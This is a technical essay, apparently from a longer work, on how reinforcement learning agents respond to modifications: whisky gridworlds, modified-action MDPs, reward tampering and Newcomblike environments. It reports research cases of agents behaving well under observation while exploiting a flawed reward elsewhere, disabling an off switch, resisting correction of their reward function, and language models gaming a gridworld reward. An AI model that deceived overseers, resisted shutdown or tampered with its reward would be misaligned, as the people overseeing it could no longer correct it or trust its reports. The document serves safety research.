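*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a gold coin worth 50 points. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent acts mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the coin. The agent can observe whether it is drunk, and the effect ends with the episode. Earlier work had covered agents that can predict how a change to their own program will affect them, and such agents can avoid harming themselves.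 Leike and colleagues designed their test for agents that have to learn the effects from experience, which researchers had mostly not studied.

### Why Q-learning drinks

In a two-state version, a sober agent chooses between a short road, which gives a reward of 1 and makes it permanently drunk, and a long road, which gives a reward of 0.8 and keeps it sober. A drunk agent chooses between a good action, which gives a reward of 1, and a bad one, which gives 0, but 90 per cent of the time its choice is replaced by one of the two actions picked at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

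Q-learning values the next state by its highest Q-value, as if the agent were certain to take that action. The good action gives a reward of 1 on every step, so being drunk appears to be worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The short road is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The long road is worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.8$, since the agent could still take the short road on the next step. Q-learning converges to drinking because the short road has the higher value.

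A drunk agent that always intends the good action actually takes it only 55 per cent of the time, because its choice takes effect 10 per cent of the time and chance picks the good action in half of the remaining 90 per cent. It earns 0.55 per step on average, for a discounted total of 5.5. The short road is therefore worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5.5 = 5.95$, while always taking the long road is worth $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. Q-learning gives up about a quarter of the available value.

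SARSA's update uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so its target includes the mistakes the agent makes while drunk. If the agent gradually stops exploring while sober, the target values are 5.95 for the short road and 8 for the long one, and SARSA learns to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues saw a related effect in Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning. When its updates used three steps of real experience, they included some of the drunken stumbling and Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so the researchers had to limit the updates to one step.

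But SARSA's better target does not help an agent that gets only one life. After the first drink the agent is never sober again, so the entry for the short road is updated only once. This violates the infinite-visits condition in both algorithms' theorems. If the table starts at zero and the first step size is 1, the entry becomes 1 and stays there.

Reducing exploration over time does not solve this. Suppose the agent prefers the long road and explores with probability $0.5/n$ on its $n$th sober choice, picking a road at random when it does. Its chance of still being sober after 10,000 choices is about 8 per cent, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If exploration faded fast enough to give the agent a nonzero chance of staying sober forever, the agent would try the short road only finitely many times. Leike and colleagues avoid the problem because their agent starts each episode sober.

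### Putting the exploration rate in the state

A designer can repair Q-learning's target with two changes. The state has to record the exploration rate, as "sober" and "drunk" already do in the example, and the learner has to store values for the actions it intends, whether or not it carries them out. Recording the exploration rate is not enough by itself. Leike and colleagues' agents could observe when they were drunk, but Q-learning's target was still calculated as if they would have perfect control afterwards.

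With both changes, intending the good action while drunk gives an average reward of 0.55, and intending the bad one gives 0.45. These averages depend only on the state and the intended action, so the problem is again an ordinary MDP and the Bellman equation gives the correct values.

| Entry | Q-learning on executed actions | SARSA on executed actions | Q-learning on intended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
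| Sober, short road | 10 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Sober, long road | 9.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drunk, good action | 10 | 5.95 | 5.5 |
| Drunk, bad action | 9 | 4.95 | 5.4 |

The repair corrects what Q-learning converges to, but it does not provide the infinitely many visits that convergence requires. The agent still needs restarts, or someone has to tell it the probabilities.

A designer also cannot move the whole learner into the state this way. Moving the exploration rate works because something outside the state still chooses the intended action. If the state also contained the Q-table and the rule that updates and uses it, nothing outside the state would be left to choose the action, as in the closed chain of an MDPEA. The designer could add an outer learner to choose for the inner one, but the outer learner's own table and update rule would be outside the world, where the whisky could not directly change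 them.

### Modified actions

Whisky is one of many things that can make an agent's action differ from its decision. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers them with a general model, the *modified-action MDP*. It is an ordinary MDP with an added function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ actually takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the drunk agent, $P_A(a \mid \pi, \text{drunk}) = 0.1\,\pi(a \mid \text{drunk}) + 0.45$. The function can also describe a worn actuator or a supervisor who blocks certain moves. Because it can depend on the entire policy, the supervisor may check what the agent would do in other states before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model's causal diagram to show that the agent sees the state, but not the modification, before deciding.

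In an ordinary MDP, several definitions of the best policy agree. Langlois and Everitt show that they no longer agree once something modifies the agent's actions, and that different algorithms follow different definitions. SARSA splits into *Virtual SARSA*, which updates with an action drawn from the agent's policy, and *Empirical SARSA*, which updates with the action the agent actually takes. They also test an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and moves towards those that get more reward.

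| Algorithm | What it converges to | Whisky | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best values for the MDP without modifications | Drinks | Leaves it working |
| Virtual SARSA | The same values | Drinks | Leaves it working |
| Empirical SARSA | Values that allow for later modifications but not for one to the current action; needs a solution to exist | Avoids | Disables it |
| Evolution strategy | No convergence theorem; searches for the policy with the highest actual reward | Avoids | Disables it |

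All three theorems require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. Occasional random choices no longer guarantee this. If a supervisor always stops a robot from stepping onto the stairs, the robot can intend to take that step a million times without ever updating the entry for it.

Leike and colleagues attributed the whisky results to SARSA being *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning is off-policy. Virtual SARSA undermines that explanation, because it is also on-policy but still drinks the whisky. The important difference is whether the update uses the modified actions.

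Empirical SARSA may have no policy to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, actions 1 and 2 end the episode with rewards of 2 and −2, while action 3 gives a reward of 1, after which the agent chooses again. If the policy is certain to choose action 3, the environment substitutes action 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always chooses action 1 should switch to action 3, because taking it once would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. But once the agent always chooses action 3, its next choice will be replaced by action 2, so action 3 is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ and the agent should switch back. Mixing actions 1 and 3 is not stable either, because action 3 is then worth more than 2 and the agent should choose it every time.

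When a solution does exist, it need not be unique, although Langlois and Everitt also claim that it is and that Empirical SARSA converges to it. Suppose a robot can tidy a shelf for 1 point or walk into a workshop for 0 points. In the workshop, a supervisor steers the robot into a job worth 2 points with probability 0.9 if its policy is to enter, and with probability 0.1 if its policy is to tidy. Otherwise it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.62$ for a robot that enters, so it should keep entering. For a robot that tidies, entering is worth only 0.18, so it should keep tidying. Both policies are solutions, and early luck can decide which one the learner settles on.

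Langlois and Everitt's proof compares the learner's current table with the solution and uses the same next-action probabilities for both, although a supervisor might respond to the two tables differently. This error resembles the hidden assumption in the Bellman proof. The results for Q-learning and Virtual SARSA still hold because their updates do not involve the supervisor's response. Empirical SARSA's result also holds in the whisky example, where the share of random actions is the same for every policy.

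The differences between the algorithms show up clearly in an experiment with an overseer. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the place it did not choose. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting pays 1 and 3. Before a real task, the overseer simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and each reached the same policy every time:

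- **Q-learning and Virtual SARSA** chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The overseer kept catching them, and their average reward works out at −2.6.
- **Empirical SARSA** foresaw the intervention and exploited the simulation, which nobody checked, for an average of 0.6.
- **The evolution strategy** worked honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7. A fully honest agent would have averaged 1.8.

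The algorithm that earned the most reward did so by deceiving its overseer. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA may be preferable here because their failures make the flawed reward obvious.

Ignoring a modification can therefore be useful. One example is *safe interruptibility*, an idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, which requires that an agent that people often interrupt still learn the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions on exploration. In the off-switch test, the agent can press a button that prevents anyone from interrupting it. The algorithms that drank the whisky left this button alone, while those that avoided the whisky pressed it.

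A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which changes count as part of the world. If Q-learning stores intended actions, drunkenness becomes part of the transition probabilities, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. If it stores executed actions when a supervisor interrupts it, it ignores the interruptions. But the designer has to know in advance which changes the agent ought to care about. This approach also fails when the modification depends on what the policy would do in other states, as with the overseer who runs simulations, because one intended action does not contain enough information to predict the overseer's response.

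### Testing a change on a copy

Miles made the whisky's effect permanent, in keeping with his view that real environments cannot be reset. His agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten randomly placed walls. It sees the four neighbouring cells, gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then returns to its starting position. The whisky gives no reward, unlike the original, and sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the 20,000-step run.

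He compared ordinary Q-learning with an algorithm of his own, *just-copy-it*, which tests modifications on a disposable clone:

1. The agent runs Q-learning but takes only actions that will not modify it, and it records its average reward.
2. When it finds an untested modification nearby, and enough time has passed since the last test, it creates a clone that takes the modification. The clone runs ordinary Q-learning and can't make clones itself.
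3. The agent waits for 1,000 steps and records the clone's reward.
4. It deletes the clone. If the clone's average reward was higher than its own, the agent takes the modification too. In either case, it never tests that modification again.

Just-copy-it earned almost nothing while it watched its clone, but it usually ended with far more reward than Q-learning. In one run, the drunken clone happened to earn more than the original, so the original drank too. Miles attributes such mistakes to rare and variable rewards. Suppose a sober agent reaches the goal five times in 1,000 steps on average and a drunk one four times, with both counts varying at random. The drunk clone would reach the goal more often in about 31 per cent of trials. If the trials were ten times as long, the figure would fall to about 13 per cent.

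In a second version, Miles added "java", which sets the exploration rate back to 0.05. Q-learning now did well, and Miles concludes that it learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. The reward alone doesn't establish that. Q-learning's target includes no value for being sober, and a drunk agent wandering a small grid will eventually step on the java by accident. Once sober, it mostly follows its table to the goal, so it may stay sober without having learned anything about either drink.

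A third version added "soap", which erases the Q-table. Q-learning did badly because the soap erased what it had learned each time. Just-copy-it learned to avoid the soap permanently, since only the clone lost its memory. Miles accepts that the method would fail if the soap could also erase the memories of other agents.

The clone trials also identified several useful changes, such as a lower exploration rate and legs that could cover two cells at a time. However, the agent consistently rejected a camera that would have let it see farther, because the better view required a larger Q-table, which the clone could not fill in 1,000 steps. A short trial favours changes that help quickly. It can also miss delayed harm, as in Miles's example of a bomb that takes a million steps to go off.

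His other experiment, the *file organiser*, is closer to the situation of a program on a real computer. The agent earns reward by sorting files while a simulated user keeps adding, changing and deleting them. Three of the files are programs. One gives the agent a faster sorting method, one removes all its sorting methods and one erases its Q-table. Miles ran three agents for 500,000 steps:

| Agent | Can it run programs? | Result |
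|---|---|---|
| Just-copy-it | Yes, after testing them on a clone | Gained the faster method and avoided both harmful programs |
| Q-learning | No | Did well enough with the slower method |
| Q-learning | Yes | Ran the program that removes its sorting methods and ended up earning nothing |

### How much the clone explains

The grid comparison gives just-copy-it a large advantage. It has five extra sensors, four that report whether a neighbouring cell will modify the agent and one that reports the clone's reward. It also has five extra actions for creating and deleting clones. Miles argues that ordinary Q-learning would not benefit from the extra sensors and actions, because it would create and delete clones at random and still walk onto the whisky. He is probably right, but ordinary Q-learning is too weak a baseline for this comparison.

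A better baseline would be a Q-learner that never enters a cell marked as modifying. It would avoid the whisky and the soap without making a clone, waiting 1,000 steps or risking an unlucky trial, so the sensors could account for the entire benefit in those two tests. The clone is useful only when some modifications help, so the fairest comparison is between just-copy-it and the Q-learner that can't run programs. In that comparison, just-copy-it's advantage comes from the faster sorting method.

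The clone also lets the agent see what happens after an irreversible change while keeping its own memory and exploration rate intact, which it could not do if it made the change to itself. Restarting an episode gives an experimenter a similar benefit. The method works only if the agent can make a faithful copy and the trial does no lasting damage to anything else. Because just-copy-it tests each modification only once, it never corrects a mistaken judgment.

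Experiments with language models also suggest that the same two things help: an intact memory and another attempt. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a whisky grid in which the flask was described only as an item worth 5 points. With fixed instructions, both models took the flask in every final-round episode and typically scored about 1 point. Gallego then let them review the rewards from three episodes at a time and write themselves new instructions. After one round, both switched to the detour, which was worth 44 points. The whisky randomised the models' moves but did not affect their notes or reasoning, and its effect did not carry over to the next episode.

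Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models without telling them anything about rewards or dangers. They report that all four nearly solved the whisky grid, with average scores between 43.8 and 47.9. But they put the maximum at about 45, so GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9 suggests that it sometimes collected the whisky bonus. A high score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model avoided the whisky.

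### Rewards that the agent can rewrite

In Miles's model, the reward comes from outside the universe. On a real computer, it usually comes from a program, which a capable agent might be able to edit. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) represent that program by a variable $\Theta_t$ that can change over time. The agent's reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the rest of the world's state.

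In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the reward program starts out with the two reversed. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two special tiles, each of which switches the reward for one type of object between −1 and +1.

Standard theory treats this case like the cleaning robot's covered dust sensor. If the state includes $\Theta_t$, the Bellman equation still has a unique solution, and an optimal agent tampers by setting both rewards to +1, then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, while the designer's intended reward would be −1.

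Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP isn't enough to define tampering, because the definition also requires specifying which part of the world is the reward program and which changes to it are legitimate.

Their main remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is *current-reward-function optimisation*. At time $k$, the agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores all of it with the reward function it has now. It replaces the usual objective, on the left, with the one on the right:

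$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Switching the rock reward to +1 no longer makes rocks more valuable in the agent's current plans. But if the reward function changes, the agent pursues a different goal. It may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways to plan for such reversals.

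One kind of agent expects that if its reward function is changed, its later decisions will follow the new one. It tries to keep the current function so that its future actions still serve its current goal. In the example, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. This agent has an incentive to resist correction, though it has none to raise its own rewards.

The other kind of agent plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever, so it has no reason to seek or avoid changes to the function. In the example, it gathers diamonds as the designer intended, partly because the user stands on its direct route. An indifferent agent would not make a detour to be corrected, and it would not protect its reward function from accidental damage.

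The indifferent agent resembles Q-learning with an off switch, because both plan as if nobody will interfere. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally lead to indifference, and some versions of SARSA to self-preservation. However, ordinary Q-learning will learn to edit its reward program if it learns from the rewards it receives, the state includes the program, and it visits every state and action enough times. To become indifferent, it would have to calculate every reward with its current reward function.

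The Bellman proof still works for the indifferent agent, but only for one reward function at a time. Each function defines an ordinary MDP with its own best policy, and the agent switches policies whenever the function changes. No theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses over its lifetime, because it no longer tries to maximise the total reward it receives. Unlike Q-learning, it also needs a model that predicts the results of its plans and a reward function it can apply to imagined situations.

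The guarantee of indifference needs two further assumptions. The reward function must score only the state of the world, not the reward function itself, and it must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Privacy is a strong assumption for an embedded agent. If other agents can read its reward function, the agent may want to change that function to persuade them that it will cooperate. Sensors in an MDPEA can read other agents' brains, so the assumption would fail for any goal stored in a brain.

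Current-reward-function optimisation also does not protect the reward function's inputs. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, an agent gets reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. When Çağatan and Zhao gave this grid to GPT-5-mini, the model received an average reward of 13.3 but scored only 3.4 for plants it had really watered. They also trained smaller models directly on several of the grids, which raised the models' reward without improving the hidden score for what the designer wanted.

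Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers putting on the bucket can still believe the plants are dry. But its beliefs come from a predictive model, which the agent might also alter, so the designer has to make the agent indifferent to changes in that model as well. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent must sometimes be able to tell from its observations whether it has done the task.

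## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

A self-driving car can change how other people drive just by being predictable. Suppose a company tests careful driving by having each car pick a careful or an aggressive style at random every morning. Other drivers can't tell which style a car has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so the company makes all its cars careful. Other drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and they start cutting them off. Journeys become longer than they were on careful days in the trial, and part of the safety benefit disappears.

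Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a story like this to introduce the *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP), a model of a *policy-dependent environment*. An NDP has the states, actions and discount factor of an MDP, but its transitions and rewards take the policy as an extra input:

$$T(s, a, \pi), \qquad R(s, a, s', \pi).$$

The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker and the overseer in Langlois and Everitt's experiment both respond to a policy in this way. An NDP also specifies what would happen if the agent took an action that its policy never takes, so comparing actions doesn't cause the division by zero that occurred in the closed chain. The NDP is still only a partial embedding, because the learning rule stays outside the environment, which can respond to the policy but can't rewrite the Q-table.

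Bell and colleagues could have designed a new learner for these environments. They give three reasons for studying ordinary value-based learners, such as Q-learning, instead:

- Most real environments are only partly Newcomblike. A car's braking distance depends on how hard it brakes, whatever its policy.
- Value-based algorithms are mature, while a learner for general NDPs would have to start from scratch.
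- The ordinary algorithms sometimes succeed anyway. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some of them learn to play each move a third of the time, which is optimal.

### Newcomb's problem

The model is named after a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

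In Bell and colleagues' version, the small prize is worth 5 and the large one 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how any random choice will turn out, so if the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the opaque box is full with probability $p$. The expected rewards are

$$q(\text{one box}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{two boxes}) = 5 + 10p.$$

Taking both boxes is better by 5 for every $p$. But the value of the policy as a whole is

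$$V(p) = p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5, the lowest value of any policy. Causal decision theorists recommend two boxes and evidential decision theorists one, a disagreement that also separates two versions of AIXI.

The Bellman optimality equation fails here. With only one state and a discount factor of zero, it reduces to the claim that the best policy's value equals the highest action-value. Under the one-box policy the action-values are 10 and 15, so the value should be 15. No policy earns that much, because to get 15 every time an agent would have to take both boxes while following a policy of taking one.

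The maximisation in the equation changes the action but leaves the environment's response as it was, which does no harm in an MDP.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable*, a term from decision theory, if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

In another old puzzle, *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the man's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find him. The man gets 10 if he avoids Death and 0 if he doesn't. He does better in whichever city he is less likely to choose, so the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

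The *coordination game* has several ratifiable policies. The agent plays against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if their choices differ.

| Problem | $p$ is the chance of | Reward for that action | Reward for the other | Value of the policy | Best $p$ | Ratifiable $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Taking one box | $10p$ | $5+10p$ | $5+5p$ | 1 | 0 |
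| Death in Damascus | Staying | $10(1-p)$ | $10p$ | $20p(1-p)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coordination game | Choosing $a$ | $2p$ | $1-p$ | $3p^2-2p+1$ | 1 | 0, 1/3 and 1 |

The three ratifiable policies in the coordination game have expected rewards of 1, 2/3 and 2. The mixed one earns the least of any policy, since the expected reward $3p^2-2p+1$ reaches its minimum at $p = 1/3$. So we can infer very little about a policy's reward from ratifiability alone.

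Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every *continuous* NDP has at least one ratifiable policy. An NDP is continuous if a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the transition probabilities and expected rewards. Each policy has a set of best responses, which are the policies that take only the best actions in the environment that the original policy produces. This set is never empty, and any blend of two members is also a member. Continuity ensures that if a sequence of policies approaches a limit, and their best responses approach a limit too, the second limit is a best response to the first. Under these conditions, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some policy is a best response to itself and is therefore ratifiable.

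Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus whenever the man's chance of staying there is at least 50 per cent, and to Aleppo otherwise. If his chance of staying is 50 per cent or more, he should flee with certainty, and if it is lower, he should stay with certainty, so no policy is ratifiable. Langlois and Everitt's example with no solution for Empirical SARSA has a similar jump, because the environment intervenes only if the policy is certain to choose a particular action. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to be common in practice. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's action probabilities by running the code many times, and such estimates make the response continuous.

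### What a learner can converge to

Bell and colleagues' central theorem states that if a learner's policy converges, the limiting policy is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often, provided the learner meets two conditions. First, in the limit, it must take only actions with the highest Q-values, or very nearly the highest. Second, if its policy converges, its Q-values must converge to the true action-values under the limiting policy.

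If a Q-learner in Newcomb's problem settled on taking one box, the predictor would almost always fill the opaque box. The learner would occasionally explore by taking both boxes and get about 15 instead of its usual 10. Its value estimates would come to reflect the difference, and it would switch to taking both. The learner therefore either settles on two boxes, which earns half as much as settling on one would, or never settles.

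Tabular Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA all meet the second condition in continuous NDPs, given endless exploration and suitable step sizes. The proof assumes that the policy converges. Continuity then makes the transition probabilities and rewards converge too, so the errors shrink by a factor of $\gamma$, as in the ordinary Bellman argument, apart from disturbances that fade away. Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-table converges, but there is no equivalent general theorem for NDPs.

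If a learner stops exploring some actions, its Q-values need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, so the theorem requires only that all the actions in its final policy have equal value. Any deterministic policy satisfies this condition. A learner could therefore take one box forever if it stopped trying two-boxing early enough.

Even the weaker requirement can exclude the best policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, two actions pay

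$$R(a_1) = 1 - 100\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2, \qquad R(a_2) = -100\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of $a_1$. The best policy takes $a_1$ with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But $a_1$ always pays 1 more than $a_2$, so no mixture gives the two actions equal value. A learner that explores forever can converge only to $a_1$, which then pays −24. One that stops exploring might settle on $a_2$, for −25.

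### Learners that never settle

Some learners cannot converge to any policy even though a ratifiable one exists. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest Q-value except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries something else. As ε falls to zero, the learner always puts nearly all its probability on one action, so it cannot converge to a fair coin toss, the only ratifiable policy in Death in Damascus.

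A *softmax* learner chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where the temperature $\beta$ falls over time. It can keep mixing actions at low temperatures as long as their Q-values stay close enough together. In a variant of Death in Damascus, the man gets 5 if Death finds him in Aleppo, and the best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3. The learner can hold that mixture only if its two Q-values differ by about $0.69\beta$.

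Bell and colleagues simulated this variant for 5,000 steps at many cooling rates, with at least 20,000 runs for each. The softmax learner reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. With temperature $n^{-\alpha}$ at step $n$, the trend in the success rate changes abruptly around $\alpha = 0.5$. After further tests with 510,000 runs at each setting near that point, they were convinced that the change was real, but they do not explain it.

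Slow cooling does not always help. Their *Repellor Problem* has three actions arranged in a circle, with expected rewards

$$R(a_i) = \pi(a_{i+1}) + 4 \cdot 13^3\, \pi(a_i) \prod_j \big(\pi(a_j) - \tfrac14\big),$$

where the second term counts only if every action has a probability of at least 1/4. The sole ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Near that policy, however, the second term favours whichever action the learner already takes most. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the learner increases the first probability further. Once some probability drops below 1/4, only the first term remains, and each action pays best when the next one in the circle is common.

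Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges in this problem if it explores forever, uses the same step size for every action, and lets its temperature fall to zero.

They suspect that the same is true of a simpler game, *Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors*, in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the learner's own mixture of moves. They have no proof, but in five simulated runs the softmax learner's policy kept changing. The learner may be better off not settling, because the only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 per game on average and is the worst policy available. An agent that always plays rock draws every game and earns 0.

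### How often the learner takes each action

A learner's policy may keep changing while the share of time it spends on each action settles down. Bell and colleagues study this for one-state problems and for learners, such as ε-greedy ones, whose policy at any moment is nearly deterministic. They write $q_a(b)$ for the reward from taking $b$ when the policy is to take $a$, and prove three conditions on the long-run shares:

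- All actions with a positive share have the same value of $q_a(a)$, so they are equally good as permanent policies.
- If several actions have a positive share, each of them has a rival that does at least as well while it is the policy. Without one, the learner could stay with it forever.
- If the learner keeps trying an action whose share is zero, then that action must look no better than the common value under one of the main policies, or be worse than the common value as a policy of its own. (This assumes that the learner does nearly all its exploring while following the main policies.)

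In Death in Damascus, an equal split between the cities meets these conditions, but an ε-greedy learner doesn't benefit as it would from tossing a coin. On any given day its policy strongly favours one city, so Death goes there and the learner's reward is close to zero.

A learner can do better in Newcomb's problem than the convergence theorem suggests. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores 1 per cent of the time, sets each Q-value to the average of past rewards, and has mostly taken one box so far. In 1,000 rounds it takes both boxes about ten times and gets about 15 each time. When the average for two boxes rises above 10, the learner switches, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and the reward falls to about 5. Roughly ten such rounds pull the average back to 10, and the learner returns to one box. Its policy never converges, yet it takes one box about 98 per cent of the time and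 earns nearly 10 per round. The third condition permits this because always taking both boxes earns less than always taking one. A learner that starts out taking both boxes does not do this well, because the opaque box is almost always empty when it tries taking only that box.

In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, even the share of each move seems not to settle, which is another conjecture supported by simulation. With ε at 0.01, all five of Bell and colleagues' runs swung between the moves in longer and longer cycles. Given the game's payoffs, a learner that cycles this way averages about −0.09 per game, far better than −3.

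### Half of the gradient is missing

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in the direction that increases reward. Bell and colleagues leave them to future work, but their version of Newcomb's problem is simple enough to test one by hand. Writing $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the rewards from one box and two, the derivative of the policy's value is

$$V'(p) = \underbrace{q_1(p) - q_2(p)}_{-5} + \underbrace{p\,q_1'(p) + (1-p)\,q_2'(p)}_{+10} = +5.$$

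The first part is the effect of choosing one box more often while the predictor's response stays fixed. The second is the effect of the predictor filling the opaque box more often.

The standard estimator multiplies each reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. That derivative is $1/p$ for one box and $-1/(1-p)$ for two, so the estimator's average is

$$p \cdot \frac{1}{p} \cdot 10p \;-\; (1-p) \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot (5+10p) = -5.$$

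The estimator contains only the first part and points the wrong way. More data would not help, because it is wrong on average. An agent that follows it will learn to take both boxes.

The error is sometimes less harmful. In Death in Damascus, both parts equal $10 - 20p$, so the standard estimator has the right direction but half the right size.

One remedy is to compare whole policies. Taking one box half the time earns 7.5, and taking it 60 per cent of the time earns 8, which gives the correct slope of 5. The evolution strategy that Langlois and Everitt tested works this way. But the environment must have time to respond to each trial policy before anyone measures the reward. The car company's trial failed because other drivers could not respond to a style that changed at random every morning, so the company measured only the first part of the gradient.

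### Performative reinforcement learning

A separate line of research began with systems that change the people who use them, such as recommendation algorithms that alter viewers' tastes. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment in which each policy $\pi$ produces its own MDP, $M(\pi)$. They call a policy *performatively optimal* if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it, and *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the MDP it produces. Stability is essentially ratifiability, apart from states the policy never reaches. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is performatively optimal and taking both is performatively stable.

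Mandal and colleagues argue that Bell and colleagues' model doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium, because the environment's response to a policy can be random. That seems too strong, since ratifiability is an equilibrium notion and uses expected rewards, which are well defined even if the response is random.

Their method, *repeated retraining*, deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, finds the best policy for the new environment, and repeats. In Newcomb's problem, this reaches two-boxing after one round and stays there. In Death in Damascus, it can alternate between the cities forever, with a reward of zero each time.

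To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. If $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$, which discourages the agent from concentrating on a few state-action pairs. In Death in Damascus, each round of retraining then multiplies the difference between the probability of staying and one half by $-10/\lambda$, as long as the result is a valid probability. With $\lambda = 20$, a 70 per cent chance of staying becomes 40 per cent, then 55 per cent, and approaches one half over further rounds. With $\lambda$ below 10, the swings grow instead.

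Their general theorem works in a similar way. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ times the change in $d$, and it guarantees convergence to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The bound is very demanding. With ten states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ and fixed transitions, $\lambda$ must exceed about 76,000. The penalty is then at least 95,000, while rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to no more than 10, so the guaranteed solution almost ignores the reward. Weaker penalties may well work in practice, but the theorem does not cover them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the result to environments that take several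 rounds to adapt, under a comparable condition.

More recent methods aim for the optimal policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gradient by comparing the values of slightly different policies, so their estimate includes the environment's response. They prove that the method reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time if the response is smooth, every policy visits every state often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the strength of the response. This policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus, so it may not be optimal for the reward alone.

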